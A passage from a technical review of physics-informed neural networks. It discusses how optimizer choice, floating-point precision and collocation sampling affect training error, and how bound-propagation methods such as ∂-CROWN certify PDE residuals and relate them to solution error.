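In *Challenges in Training PINNs* (2024), Rathore, Lei and colleagues traced slow training to ill-conditioning, a large condition number caused by the derivatives in the residual. They compared L-BFGS with Adam, the standard optimizer in machine learning, which uses only gradients. Adam followed by L-BFGS did better than either alone, and a new optimizer that used more curvature information improved the results further.

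De Ryck and Mishra's model of the Poisson equation, a sum of waves, also shows how misleading the loss curve can be. Take ten sine waves with frequencies 1 to 10, and let $e_k$ be the error in the coefficient of frequency $k$. The squared residual is proportional to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} k^4 e_k^2.$$

Suppose every $e_k$ starts at 1, so the sum is 25,333. If the gradient descent step size is set to remove the steepest component exactly, each step multiplies $e_k$ by $1-k^4/10^4$. After 1,000 steps the sum has fallen to about 1.5. The loss is about 17,000 times smaller, but $e_1$, the error in the smoothest and most visible part of the solution, has only fallen to 0.90.

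The factor $k^4$ makes the high frequencies converge first in this model, the reverse of spectral bias. A real PINN has both effects, and which frequencies lag depends on the network and the equation.

### Arithmetic precision

Most neural networks run in single precision (FP32), which keeps about seven significant digits. Engineering solvers usually run in double precision (FP64), which keeps about sixteen. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same network in both precisions on four equations that PINN researchers use as standard failure cases. The network had three hidden layers of 512 neurons and was trained with L-BFGS, using a regular grid of 10,201 interior collocation points. The errors below are mean absolute errors relative to the size of the solution.

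| Equation | Training loss, single | Training loss, double | Error, single | Error, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection ($\beta=50$) | 0.0133 | 0.000005 | 69% | 0.59% |
| Reaction | 0.199 | 0.00001 | 98% | 2.7% |
| Wave | 0.0174 | 0.000042 | 27% | 0.80% |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.470 | 0.000013 | 97% | 1.6% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to the optimizer's stopping test. L-BFGS stops when the changes between steps fall below a tolerance, which they give as $10^{-7}$. In single precision, the smallest change that registers in a number near 1 is about $1.2\times10^{-7}$. Rounding can therefore erase useful changes, and the program then reports convergence. The corresponding limit in double precision is $2.2\times10^{-16}$.

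Their most convincing experiment starts from a network that had already failed on convection in single precision. They switched to double precision and continued training from the same weights for 2,000 iterations. The loss fell slightly and the error fell steeply. If the failed network had been in a separate local minimum, the loss would have had to rise before the network could leave it, but it did not have to. They also tried 2,000 random initializations in single precision, and all of them failed. That would be surprising if good and bad minima were both common and the starting point determined which one the network reached.

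As a rule of thumb, solving a linear system with a condition number of $10^7$ can lose about seven digits, which is all that single precision has. An optimizer that relies on curvature estimates faces the same loss when the problem is ill-conditioned. In *Curvature-aware dynamic precision approach for physics-informed neural networks*, Shao, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2026) saved computing time by using double precision only for some steps. Every ten steps, their program estimates how much the curvature varies between recent search directions. It uses double precision only when this variation is large or changing quickly, or when single-precision updates become tiny. On the four benchmark equations, this matched the accuracy of full double precision in less time, but they had to choose the switching threshold separately for each equation.

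The table shows that double precision reduced the training loss on the same grid of points by factors of about 400 to 36,000, so most of the single-precision networks' training loss was optimization error. In the reaction and Allen–Cahn runs, the training loss was not close to zero, contrary to the usual description of these failures.

### A small residual only at the collocation points

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, measured the residual at points not used in training, a comparison they had not seen in earlier work. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons on the convection problem at $\beta=50$, in single precision, with a grid of 400 interior collocation points, and computed the test loss at 10,000 random interior points. The training loss fell smoothly, but the test loss stayed high. Along lines through the domain, the residual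 dipped at the collocation points and was large between them.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the network returns $g(t)\sin(x-\beta t)$, where $g$ drops smoothly from 1 to 0 within a time $\delta$. Its residual is $g'(t)\sin(x-\beta t)$, and the mean square of this over the whole domain is at least

$$\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

If the 400 points form a 20 by 20 grid, the rows are about 0.05 apart in time. A solution whose drop fits between two rows has a true mean-square residual of at least 9.5, but its residual is zero at every collocation point. This solution is wrong almost everywhere, yet its training loss is zero, so no optimizer can reduce the loss further.

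In the error decomposition, this is sampling error. Dai and colleagues make a similar point in their survey in the language of numerical analysis, describing collocation as "the discretization of the training signal."

Andersen and Matsubara's second case is the wave equation in double precision. Xu and colleagues had solved it with 10,201 interior points. With a grid of only 144, Andersen and Matsubara's network failed. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because they used a smaller network than Xu and colleagues and did not rerun the large grid with it. A cleaner comparison keeps the 144 points and adds a penalty on the slope of the residual. If $F$ is the residual of the equation, that part of the loss becomes

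$$\|F\|^2 + \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\,\|\nabla F\|^2,$$

where both norms are averages over the collocation points and $\lambda_r$ sets the strength of the penalty. The boundary and starting terms get similar penalties. With this change, training succeeded.

The penalty increases the loss when the residual dips narrowly at the collocation points. It does not bias the answer, because the exact solution's residual is zero everywhere and so has zero slope. It also adds information, since each interior point now supplies three conditions on the network (the residual and its slopes in $x$ and $t$) instead of one. That could partly explain why the penalty works so well, and it is consistent with too few points being the problem. A standard penalty on the squared size of the weights, which adds no information about the equation, also eliminated the convection failure in single precision, but it needed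 more iterations and left a higher test loss.

Andersen and Matsubara class the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into two phases, as a case of true optimization difficulty. They used 4,096 interior points to resolve its sharp interfaces. In single precision, the training and test losses both stalled at a high level, so the network was not fitting even its collocation points. Double precision fixed this without any penalty, although the test loss began to rise late in training.

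Combining double precision with the slope penalty gave errors of 0.0005% for convection, 0.0011% for reaction, 0.038% for the wave equation and 0.0096% for Allen–Cahn. The first three needed at most 800 points in total, compared with more than 10,000 in Xu and colleagues' runs. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the length of training, which lasted up to a million iterations.

The two papers' measurements are mostly compatible, although their titles contradict each other. On Xu and colleagues' dense grid, the single-precision networks had high training losses that higher-precision arithmetic could reduce. On Andersen and Matsubara's small grids, the training loss was low but the test loss was high. Neither low precision nor overfitting therefore explains every failure.

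The number of training points does not predict which problem a network will have. Andersen and Matsubara's network has about 50,000 parameters and was trained on 444 points for the wave equation, so it could fit them in many ways. But Xu and colleagues' network succeeded with about 527,000 parameters and 10,504 points, which are also far too few to determine it. A more likely reason for its success is that the gaps in the grid were small compared with the features of the solution.

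### How accurate second-order optimizers have become

Optimizers that use curvature directly have reduced the error of some PINNs almost to the limits of double precision. Most of the recent ones build on the Gauss–Newton method. Let $r$ be the list of residuals at all the training points, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters. For a small change $p$ in the parameters, the residuals become approximately $r + Jp$. The method chooses the $p$ that makes this as small as possible, with a penalty $\lambda$ on long steps:

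$$p = -\left(J^{\mathsf T}J + \lambda I\right)^{-1} J^{\mathsf T} r.$$

Gauss–Newton has an advantage over gradient descent when the loss is steep in one direction and shallow in another. Suppose the residual changes at rate 1 along the steep direction and 0.01 along the shallow one. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 removes all of the residual in the steep direction but only 0.01% of it in the shallow one. A Gauss–Newton step with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ removes 99% in the shallow direction too, as long as the linear approximation holds.

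The drawback is the amount of computation, because the matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. Webb, Jerad and Cartis (2026), in *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, use random combinations of rows and columns to compress $J$ to a square matrix, with a side between a third and a half of the number of parameters. Their program first searches for a region where steps need very little of the penalty $\lambda$, even if the loss falls slowly, and only then reduces the loss aggressively. They argue that a large early improvement can lead to a poor minimum.

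For the Burgers equation, a simple model of a steepening wave, the relative error was $8\times10^{-14}$ after about six minutes on one graphics processor. The best earlier result cited was $1.6\times10^{-8}$ in 48 minutes. For a five-dimensional Poisson equation, the error was $3\times10^{-16}$, about the rounding error of double precision. For a ten-dimensional version, it was $6\times10^{-12}$, compared with about $10^{-5}$ before. Results for harder flow problems remain less accurate. For steady flow in a box with a moving lid, the error fell from 1.4% to 0.011%.

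These results are strong evidence that optimization was the main source of error in earlier PINNs for such problems. The Burgers network represents the solution to about 13 digits with only 11,285 parameters, so networks that stopped at four or five digits did not lack capacity.

The results also show that single precision doesn't explain the large errors by itself. Webb and colleagues used it to solve the Burgers equation to an error of $4.8\times10^{-7}$ in under ten seconds and a wave problem to $5.4\times10^{-7}$. Single precision limits the final accuracy, but errors of 27% or 69% also require an optimizer that handles rounding poorly on an ill-conditioned loss.

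Webb and colleagues write that overfitting is not a genuine concern for PINNs, because the residual comes from the equation and not from noisy data. Andersen and Matsubara's results show that this is not true in general, but it is reasonable for Webb and colleagues' own experiments, which use at least 49,000 training points for networks with at most about 17,000 parameters.

*Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) extends earlier convergence results for gradient-based PINN training to regularized Newton and Gauss–Newton methods. The results apply in the limit of infinitely many neurons, so they do not give the optimization error of a finite network.

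### Problems that better optimizers have not solved

Changing the architecture can matter as much as changing the optimizer. Morrow and colleagues tested six architectures on a model of ultrasound in liquid metal, where the pressure oscillates rapidly across the container. They trained the networks in double precision, using Adam followed by self-scaled BFGS, a relative of L-BFGS. Five established architectures failed, including a standard PINN and two designed for high frequencies. The sixth, a shallow network that applies tanh to adjustable polynomials, reached relative errors of around 1%. Training also used 136 values from a conventional solver, so this was not a purely physics-informed test.

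They found an even sharper dependence in a vibrating steel beam, whose equation has a fourth derivative, where accurate training needed the right architecture, optimizer and precision together. For the second mode of vibration, the shallow network's median relative error over five initializations was $1.1\times10^{-6}$ with self-scaled BFGS in double precision, 1.4 with the same optimizer in single precision, and 5.6 with Adam alone in double precision. A standard PINN had an error of about 1 with every combination of optimizer and precision.

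Morrow and colleagues attribute this to how easily the architectures train, not to what they can represent. This is plausible, particularly since a few standard PINNs reached errors of about 0.1% on the beam's first mode while the median run failed. But they did not test Webb and colleagues' Gauss–Newton method, so their subtitle's claim that curvature-aware optimization and FP64 "are not enough" holds only for the optimizers they tried.

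### Measurements that separate the causes

Evaluating the residual at many fresh points takes little compute and needs no reference solution. If the fresh residual is much larger than the training residual, the network has a sampling problem, and more training points or a slope penalty should help. If both residuals are high and close to each other, the cause is optimization or approximation error. Fresh points can still miss a narrow spike, which only a guaranteed bound on the residual can rule out.

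The training loss itself limits how large the optimization error can be. Write $R_N$ for the square root of the loss, as before, and $R_{\min}$ for the lowest value that any network of the same architecture can reach on the same points. Since $R_{\min}$ cannot be negative, the shortfall $R_N - R_{\min}$ is at most $R_N$. If a second network of the same architecture reaches a lower value $R_N'$, then

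$$R_N - R_N' \;\le\; R_N - R_{\min} \;\le\; R_N.$$

For Xu and colleagues' convection problem, the average losses give $R_N \approx 0.115$ in single precision and $R_N' \approx 0.002$ in double. The shortfall of a typical single-precision run was therefore between 0.113 and 0.115, which is nearly all of its training residual. Turning these limits on the residual into limits on the solution error requires a stability constant.

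To find a better second network, a modeller can train for longer, resume from the same weights in double precision, or switch to a Gauss–Newton method. If the training loss drops clearly, the first network had optimization error. A flat loss is much weaker evidence that it had none, because the optimizer may have stalled. Changing the precision or the optimizer is therefore more informative than adding iterations. The modeller should also check the residual at points not used in training, because a lower training loss is no improvement if that residual rises.

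When a conventional solver can provide a reference solution, one can also fit the network directly to that solution and then evaluate its PINN loss. If this loss is lower than the one PINN training reached, training missed a better network. A higher loss is inconclusive, because a network can match the solution's values closely and still have poor derivatives.

Koyamada (2026), in *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, measured how large that discrepancy can be. A network trained on 128 values of $e^x$ between $-2$ and 2 had a root-mean-square error of 0.005 in the function but 0.85 in its second derivative. The largest second-derivative error was 6.9, near $x = 2$, where the true value is about 7.4. Using 512 training points did not reliably reduce these errors. The networks were not trained on a differential equation, so this is only indirect evidence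 about PINNs, whose loss does penalize derivative errors. Because a network can fit a function's values well and its derivatives badly, the modeller should fit both the values and the derivatives of the reference solution in the fitting test.

A model whose optimum is exactly computable gives the most direct measurement. The output of a standard network is a weighted sum of the signals from its last hidden layer,

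$$u(x,t) = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,\phi_i(x,t).$$

If the equation and its boundary and initial conditions are linear, as they are for convection and the wave equation, the residual is linear in the weights $c_i$. Minimizing the loss with the hidden layers frozen is then an ordinary least-squares problem, which a standard routine can solve directly to near rounding error. For Andersen and Matsubara's architecture, the problem has 129 unknowns.

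This allows two tests. In the first, the modeller keeps the hidden layers random, trains only the output weights with the usual optimizer, and compares the result with the exact minimum. The difference shows how much error that optimizer leaves on a problem of this kind. The sum of sine waves used earlier is a model of the same type. In the second, the modeller takes a trained PINN, keeps its hidden layers fixed, solves for the output weights, and sees how far the training loss falls. Any fall is optimization error left by training. If the loss barely changes, the output weights are close to optimal for those hidden layers, but the hidden layers may still be far from the best ones.

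## Can a network's residual be bounded at every point of the domain?

A network can have a small residual at every point checked and a large one elsewhere. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from the public benchmark PDEBench. The network is a PINN that solves the diffusion–sorption equation, which describes how a contaminant spreads through groundwater while the soil binds some of it. Its largest squared residual was 0.0011 over 10,000 random points, but 21.09 over a million points. Its largest solution error was 0.99, for a solution that ranges from 0 to 1.

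Random points easily miss a small region where the residual is large. If the region fills a fraction $q$ of the domain, then $n$ independent points all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. For $q = 10^{-5}$, this is about 90% with 10,000 points and 0.005% with a million. If the region is a thousand times smaller, even a million points all miss it 99% of the time.

Sampling the residual gives only a lower limit on its largest value. An upper limit also requires knowing how much the residual can change between the sampled points, which depends on the network's weights. Bound propagation uses the weights to compute, layer by layer, upper and lower bounds that hold for every input in a region. It works on a trained network and makes no assumption about how well training went. For small PINNs in one space dimension and time, it can bound the residual everywhere in the domain, but the calculation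 may take days.

### Interval arithmetic on two neurons

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. The rules for addition and subtraction are

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

The product of the ranges $[a,b]$ and $[c,d]$ runs from the smallest to the largest of $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$. An increasing function such as tanh maps $[a,b]$ to $[\tanh a, \tanh b]$.

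Consider a network with two neurons,

$$u(x) = \tanh(2x) - \tanh(x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1.$$

The first neuron lies between 0 and 0.964 and the second between 0 and 0.762, so the subtraction rule gives $-0.762 \le u \le 0.964$. The true range of $u$ is 0 to 0.300. The bounds are valid, but they are almost six times as far apart as the true limits because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent. $u$ could equal $-0.762$ only if $x$ were 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. For the same reason, interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1]$ for $x - x$ when $x$ lies between 0 and 1, although $x - x$ is always zero.

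Splitting the domain reduces the excess. On the left half, the bounds are $-0.462$ and $0.762$, and on the right half they are $0$ and $0.502$. Together they give a range of $-0.462$ to $0.762$. Further splitting shrinks the excess roughly in proportion to the width of the pieces.

A PINN's residual also contains derivatives, so the calculation has to track ranges for $u$, $u'$ and $u''$ together. For one neuron $h=\tanh(z)$, the chain rule gives

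$$h' = s\,z', \qquad h'' = -2\tanh(z)\,s\,(z')^2 + s\,z'', \qquad s = 1-\tanh^2(z).$$

If $z = 2x$ with $x$ between 0 and 0.1, then $z'=2$ and $z''=0$, while $\tanh(z)$ lies between 0 and 0.197 and $s$ between 0.961 and 1. The rules give bounds of 1.922 and 2 for $h'$, and $-1.579$ and 0 for $h''$. The true minimum of $h''$ is $-1.517$. The computed lower bound is slightly lower because $\tanh(z)$ and $s$ do not reach their largest values at the same point.

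Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) apply this procedure to a complete PINN in the tutorial collection *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. The equation is $-u'' = \pi^2\sin(\pi x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $u=0$ at both ends. The network has one hidden layer of 32 tanh neurons and 97 parameters. Training used 50 collocation points between 0.01 and 0.99, where the root-mean-square residual ended at about 0.019. They divided the domain into 10,000 subintervals and bounded the residual on each, which proved that its size never exceeds 0.077, about four times the root-mean-square value at the training points.

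The residual was largest at the two ends of the domain, just outside the range of the collocation points. A dense scan would probably have shown the same peaks, as Howard and colleagues acknowledge, but it could not have ruled out a higher peak between the scanned points.

Rounding could invalidate such a proof, because computer arithmetic is inexact, even for addition. Howard and colleagues therefore move every lower bound down and every upper bound up to the next number the machine can store. The result is then guaranteed, provided the software's tanh and sine functions are accurate to the last digit.

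*TorchLean* (2026) formalizes the reasoning in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Its theorem covers any residual if the user has valid ranges for all its terms. If those ranges together imply that the residual is at most $\varepsilon$ throughout the domain, $\varepsilon$ is a certified tolerance. Supplying the ranges is still the difficult part.

### Replacing ranges with straight lines

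Plain intervals discard the fact that both neurons receive the same $x$. CROWN, a method that researchers developed for checking image classifiers, keeps this information by using straight lines as bounds. On the interval from 0 to 1, both neurons in the example curve downward. The chord that joins the ends of each curve therefore lies below it, and any tangent lies above it. With tangents at $x = 0.5$,

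$$0.964x \;\le\; \tanh(2x) \;\le\; 0.342 + 0.840x,$$
$$0.762x \;\le\; \tanh(x) \;\le\; 0.069 + 0.786x.$$

Subtracting the lower line of the second neuron from the upper line of the first gives an upper bound on $u$, and the opposite combination gives a lower bound:

$$-0.069 + 0.178x \;\le\; u(x) \;\le\; 0.342 + 0.078x.$$

Over the whole interval, $u$ therefore lies between $-0.069$ and $0.420$. These limits are 0.489 apart, compared with 1.726 for plain intervals and 0.300 for the true range. They are tighter than plain intervals because the slopes largely cancel in the subtraction.

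In a larger network, CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each activation function with a pair of lines. It ends with two linear functions of the network's input. A linear function on a rectangular region is largest at a corner, so the final maximum is very easy to find.

### How ∂-CROWN bounds a residual

Eiras and colleagues extended CROWN to derivatives with ∂-CROWN, which certifies bounds on the network's mismatch with the initial and boundary conditions and on the residual. Ordinary CROWN is enough for the initial condition, which involves only the network's values, but the residual takes several more steps.

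The program first runs CROWN to bound the network's output and the input $y^{(k)}$ of every activation function. It then turns to the first derivatives. If $z^{(k)}$ is the output of layer $k$, $W^{(k)}$ is the layer's weight matrix and $\sigma$ is the activation function, the chain rule gives

$$\partial_x z^{(k)} = \text{diag}\!\left[\sigma'\!\left(y^{(k)}\right)\right] W^{(k)}\, \partial_x z^{(k-1)}.$$

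For tanh, $\sigma'$ is bell-shaped, convex on both sides and concave in the middle. No single rule for choosing chords and tangents works everywhere, so Eiras and colleagues derived bounding lines for six cases, depending on which parts of the curve the input range covers. Second derivatives also involve $\sigma''$, which has ten cases. Both calculations reuse the bounds on $y^{(k)}$ from the first step instead of tracing them back to the input again, so the number of propagation steps grows linearly, not quadratically, with the number of layers.

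The next difficulty is multiplication. The Burgers residual is

$$\partial_t u + u\,\partial_x u - \frac{0.01}{\pi}\,\partial_{xx}u,$$

and its second term multiplies two quantities for which the program has only bounds. The derivative formulas contain products as well. ∂-CROWN handles them with McCormick envelopes, which are linear bounds on a product. Suppose $a$ lies between $a_L$ and $a_U$, and $b$ lies between $b_L$ and $b_U$. Neither $(a-a_L)(b-b_L)$ nor $(a_U-a)(b-b_L)$ can be negative, and multiplying them out gives

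$$a_L b + b_L a - a_L b_L \;\le\; ab \;\le\; a_U b + b_L a - a_U b_L.$$

If $u$ is between 0 and 1 and $\partial_x u$ is between $-1$ and 1, this becomes $-u \le u\,\partial_x u \le \partial_x u - u + 1$. At the centre of these ranges, where $u=0.5$ and $\partial_x u=0$, the product is 0 and the bounds are $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The error there is a quarter of the product of the ranges' widths, so halving both widths reduces it from 0.5 to 0.125.

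Substituting the linear bounds on $u$ and its derivatives into these envelopes gives linear bounds on the whole residual. These bounds are usually far too loose over the full domain, so the last step is to split the domain. The program samples the residual to estimate its range, then finds the piece of the domain whose certified bounds lie furthest outside that estimate. It divides this piece into four equal rectangles (for one space dimension and time), bounds the residual on each, and repeats. The sampled range only determines which piece is split next, so a poor sample can slow the program without making the final bound wrong.

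In about 10,000 seconds on the Burgers network, this greedy splitting produced a bound of 13.0 on the squared residual, while splitting the domain uniformly gave 151. Replacing the lines for $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ with simpler ones loosened the bound even more, to 434 after 10,000 seconds.

### What the certificates show and cost

Eiras and colleagues applied ∂-CROWN to PINNs for four equations, using networks or training methods from earlier papers. They split each domain two million times to bound the residual and ran everything on a laptop. The table gives the squared residuals.

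| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Largest of 10,000 samples | Largest of a million samples | Certified upper bound | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

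The true maximum lies between the sampled maximum and the certified bound. For the last two networks, these differ by about 1% or less. For the Burgers and Schrödinger networks, the bound is about six and seven times the sampled maximum, respectively. These values are for the squared residual, so the largest residual itself is at most 2.4 and 2.7 times the largest sampled one.

Certifying the Burgers network's residual took about 350 times as long as training the network, which took about 13 minutes. Checking the initial and boundary conditions was much faster, because each involves only a line along the edge of the domain. All but one of those checks took under ten minutes, and the other took 40.

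The 28-day diffusion–sorption run added little of practical value, since the million samples had already shown that the network was bad. Sampling is the better way to reject a network, because evaluating a million points takes a fraction of a second (0.21 seconds for one of the Burgers networks). Certification is worth the time when a network looks good, because only an upper bound can show that there is no spike in the residual between the sampled points. For the Burgers network, the bound rules out a failure like the diffusion–sorption one.

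Eiras and colleagues also compared ∂-CROWN with two existing methods on the Burgers residual, limiting each to 10,000 seconds. Plain interval propagation made five million splits, but its bound was still 2,780. LiRPA, a general tool that traces linear bounds back through the whole calculation, made only 19,000 splits but reached 178. ∂-CROWN made 130,000 splits and reached 13.0, a clear improvement but still more than 700 times the sampled maximum. Reducing the bound to 0.103 took the remaining three days.

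Training can make certification easier. Eiras and colleagues retrained the Burgers network with an adversarial method, which moves training points toward nearby points with larger residuals. The sampled maximum fell to 0.0036 and the certified bound to 0.024, and the gap between them closed after fewer splits. They could not make the method train stably on the Schrödinger equation.

### Certified averages

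The maximum residual may reflect only a tiny part of the domain. If the residual is 4.6 on 0.001% of the domain and 0.01 everywhere else, its root-mean-square value is only 0.018. Many error estimates, including Mishra and Molinaro's, use the mean-square residual, so an upper bound on that average can be more useful than a bound on the maximum.

Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, compute such bounds with their AdaQuad method. It divides the domain into boxes and uses interval arithmetic to find a lower and an upper bound on the squared residual in each. Multiplying each bound by the volume of its box and summing over all boxes gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the integral. AdaQuad then selects boxes that together account for at least a share $\theta$ of the gap between the two totals, and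 splits them.

If splitting a box reduces its gap to at most a fraction $\rho$ of what it was, each round multiplies the total gap by at most

$$1 - \theta(1-\rho).$$

With $\theta = \rho = 0.5$, this factor is 0.75, so eight rounds make the gap ten times smaller. Later rounds usually involve more boxes and take longer. Gründler and colleagues tested AdaQuad on a PINN with three hidden layers of 32 neurons for a two-dimensional Poisson equation with a steep wavefront. The gap shrank at the rate the theory predicts.

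A certified average removes the quadrature term and its unknown constant from Mishra and Molinaro's bound, because AdaQuad bounds the integral directly. AdaQuad's bound does not use the collocation points, so it holds even if the network has adapted to them.

### Neural operators and the gaps in their input grids

For a PINN, a region of inputs is a box of coordinates. Neural operators are harder to verify because software normally stores their input functions as values on a grid. A standard verifier can bound how the output changes when those values change, but many functions share the same grid values.

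Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, construct an example where this matters. The input is $\sin(2\pi x)$, sampled at eight equally spaced points. They add the perturbation

$$0.1\,\big(1-\cos(16\pi x)\big),$$

which is zero at all eight points and rises to 0.2 halfway between them. Their operator keeps the mean of the input, halves its lowest-frequency wave and discards the rest. The perturbation has a mean of 0.1, so it raises the output by 0.1 everywhere. On the grid, however, the two inputs are identical lists of numbers, so a verifier that works on the grid finds no change at all.

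Hsiang and colleagues instead propagate bounds that are functions. The program divides the domain into many small cells, and for each cell it stores bounds on a layer's value at one point and on its slope. Elsewhere in the cell, the value can differ from the one at that point by at most the slope bound times the distance. The layers of a Fourier neural operator also contain integrals over the whole domain, so the program adds a guaranteed bound on the error of its numerical integration.

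To certify a residual, they fix the input function and track derivatives of the output. No range of inputs has to pass through the network, so plain intervals stay tight. They tested this on small operators with one or two Fourier layers:

- For a one-dimensional Poisson equation, the largest residual was at most 0.1105, and the upper and lower bounds were only 0.00001 apart. The calculation took 29 seconds.
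- For a two-dimensional Poisson equation, the bound was 2.935 with a gap of 0.001, after nine minutes.
- For the Burgers equation, the root-mean-square residual was at most 0.270 with a gap of 0.004, after six minutes.

These times are far shorter than those for ∂-CROWN, but they are not directly comparable because Hsiang and colleagues used different networks and a powerful data-centre GPU instead of a laptop. Each of their residual certificates holds for only one input function, just as a grid study covers only one simulation, so a modeller who uses the operator for a hundred inputs needs a hundred certificates.

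Covering a whole set of inputs is harder. For input changes of size 0.001, their linear bounds on the one-dimensional Poisson operator's output were about five times as wide as the variation they found by sampling, and plain intervals were 56 times as wide. In two dimensions, the linear version needed too many computing resources to run, because its requirements grow with at least the fourth power of the number of cells along each side. A more refined interval method worked there and gave bounds 7.5 times as wide as the sampled variation.

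They also ran an operator for 25 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos, feeding each output back in as the next input. The certified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to around 100,000 as sharp features appeared in the predicted field. The upper and lower bounds on the maximum residual stayed within 4% of each other throughout, so the jump was a real failure of the network, not a result of loose bounds.

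Hsiang and colleagues' largest test was a weather model with 572.5 million parameters. They proved that its six-hour temperature forecast for one July afternoon did not exceed 47.240°C anywhere in a region covering California. The highest value they found by sampling was 47.194°C, and the calculation took 3.6 hours. The result shows that bound propagation can handle a very large network when the question is narrow enough. The certificate does not bound the forecast's error, because the model learned from weather data and has no stated equation from which to compute a residual. The weather data also exist only at grid points, so the certificate applies to one smooth function that the researchers fitted to them.

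### Limits of bound propagation

The computation needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Halving the width of every piece of the domain takes four times as many pieces in two dimensions and 16 times as many in four. With 1,000 divisions along each axis, a problem in one space dimension and time has a million pieces, while one in three space dimensions and time has $10^{12}$. Adaptive splitting reduces the number of pieces if the difficult regions are small. Eiras and colleagues tested only problems in one space dimension. They considered PINNs for the Navier–Stokes equations, but neither the trained networks nor the training code was public.

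Depth makes the bounds looser, because each layer receives ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. If every layer doubled the excess, eight layers would multiply it by 256. Hsiang and colleagues report such exponential growth when they propagate a range of inputs, so they did not certify how the eight-layer weather model responds to changes in its input. Gründler and colleagues fitted 100 networks with three layers of 32 neurons and 100 with one layer of 200 to a simple peak. For bounds that include derivatives, the initial gap was about ten times larger for the three-layer networks. Howard and colleagues kept their PINN to a single hidden layer because depth loosens the bounds. An engineer who expects to certify a network may therefore prefer a wide, shallow one, even if a deeper one trains better.

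Higher-order equations have a similar effect, since each extra derivative adds another chain of products to the calculation. Eiras and colleagues derived bounds for first and second derivatives and expect looser bounds for higher ones. Hsiang and colleagues' method goes up to fourth derivatives, but the operator they used for the fourth-order Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation had only one layer. The activation function also has to be smooth, which rules out ReLU for second-order equations.

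Some of the guarantees, including those of Hsiang and colleagues, do not account for floating-point error in the network calculations. This error is normally much smaller than the gap between the bounds, so it is unlikely to change an engineering decision. But a strict proof needs to round the bounds outward, as Howard and colleagues do.

### From a certified residual to the solution

The size of a residual depends on how the equation is written. Multiplying both sides by 10 makes the squared residual 100 times larger but leaves the solution unchanged. The certified bounds of 0.103 for Burgers and 0.0056 for Schrödinger therefore do not show which network is more accurate.

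Eiras and colleagues also measured solution errors by comparing each network with a conventional solver. The largest errors were 0.0038 for Burgers, 0.00007 for Schrödinger, 0.86 for Allen–Cahn and 0.99 for diffusion–sorption. The last two networks also had the large residual bounds. The Allen–Cahn network's average error was only 0.008, so the average alone would not have revealed its failure. The largest residual and the largest solution error were correlated across networks saved at different stages of training on the Burgers equation. This supports using a large residual as a warning sign, but it does not give an error bar for a particular network.

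A bound on the solution error also requires a stability constant. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) derives such a bound for a one-dimensional wave equation, and the bound is tighter when some of the certified terms are averages instead of maxima. A large constant can make the error bound useless even when the residual bound is tight. For a Helmholtz equation close to resonance, Hsiang and colleagues bounded the largest residual at 0.283, with a gap of 0.0006, but the bound on the solution error was 18, while the actual error was 0.0007.

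## When does a small residual guarantee a small error in the solution?

A small residual guarantees a small error only if the equation does not amplify small disturbances too much. The stability constant bounds this amplification, and if the constant is too large, the error bound is useless, as in the Helmholtz example. Most researchers working on this problem look for constants that are small but valid. For some equations, including those for steady heat flow and electrical conduction, a modeller can avoid the constant by computing a second field.

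### The bound for an ordinary differential equation

Suppose the exact solution satisfies $x' = f(x)$ and the network's output $\hat x$ satisfies $\hat x' = f(\hat x) + r$, where the residual $r$ is never larger than $\delta$. Suppose also that $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that

$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$$

for any two states $x$ and $y$. Subtracting the two equations shows that the error $e = x - \hat x$ grows at a rate of at most

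$$\frac{d}{dt}|e| \le L|e| + \delta.$$

If the network starts from the correct initial value, integrating this inequality up to time $T$ gives

$$|e(T)| \le \delta\,\frac{e^{LT}-1}{L}.$$

An initial error $e(0)$ would add $e^{LT}|e(0)|$ to the right-hand side. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $T = 1$, the bound is 0.00017 for $L = 1$ and 0.22 for $L = 10$. Doubling $T$ to 2 with $L = 10$ raises the bound to about 4,850.

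For the equation $x' = 10x$ with a constant residual of 0.0001, the error at $T = 1$ really is 0.22. But $x' = -10x$ has the same Lipschitz constant, and its solutions move together instead of apart. The same residual then causes an error of only 0.00001. In both cases the error is

$$\delta\,\frac{e^{\alpha T}-1}{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = 10$ for the growing equation and $\alpha = -10$ for the damped one. The Lipschitz constant ignores the sign of $\alpha$, so for the damped equation its bound is too large by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

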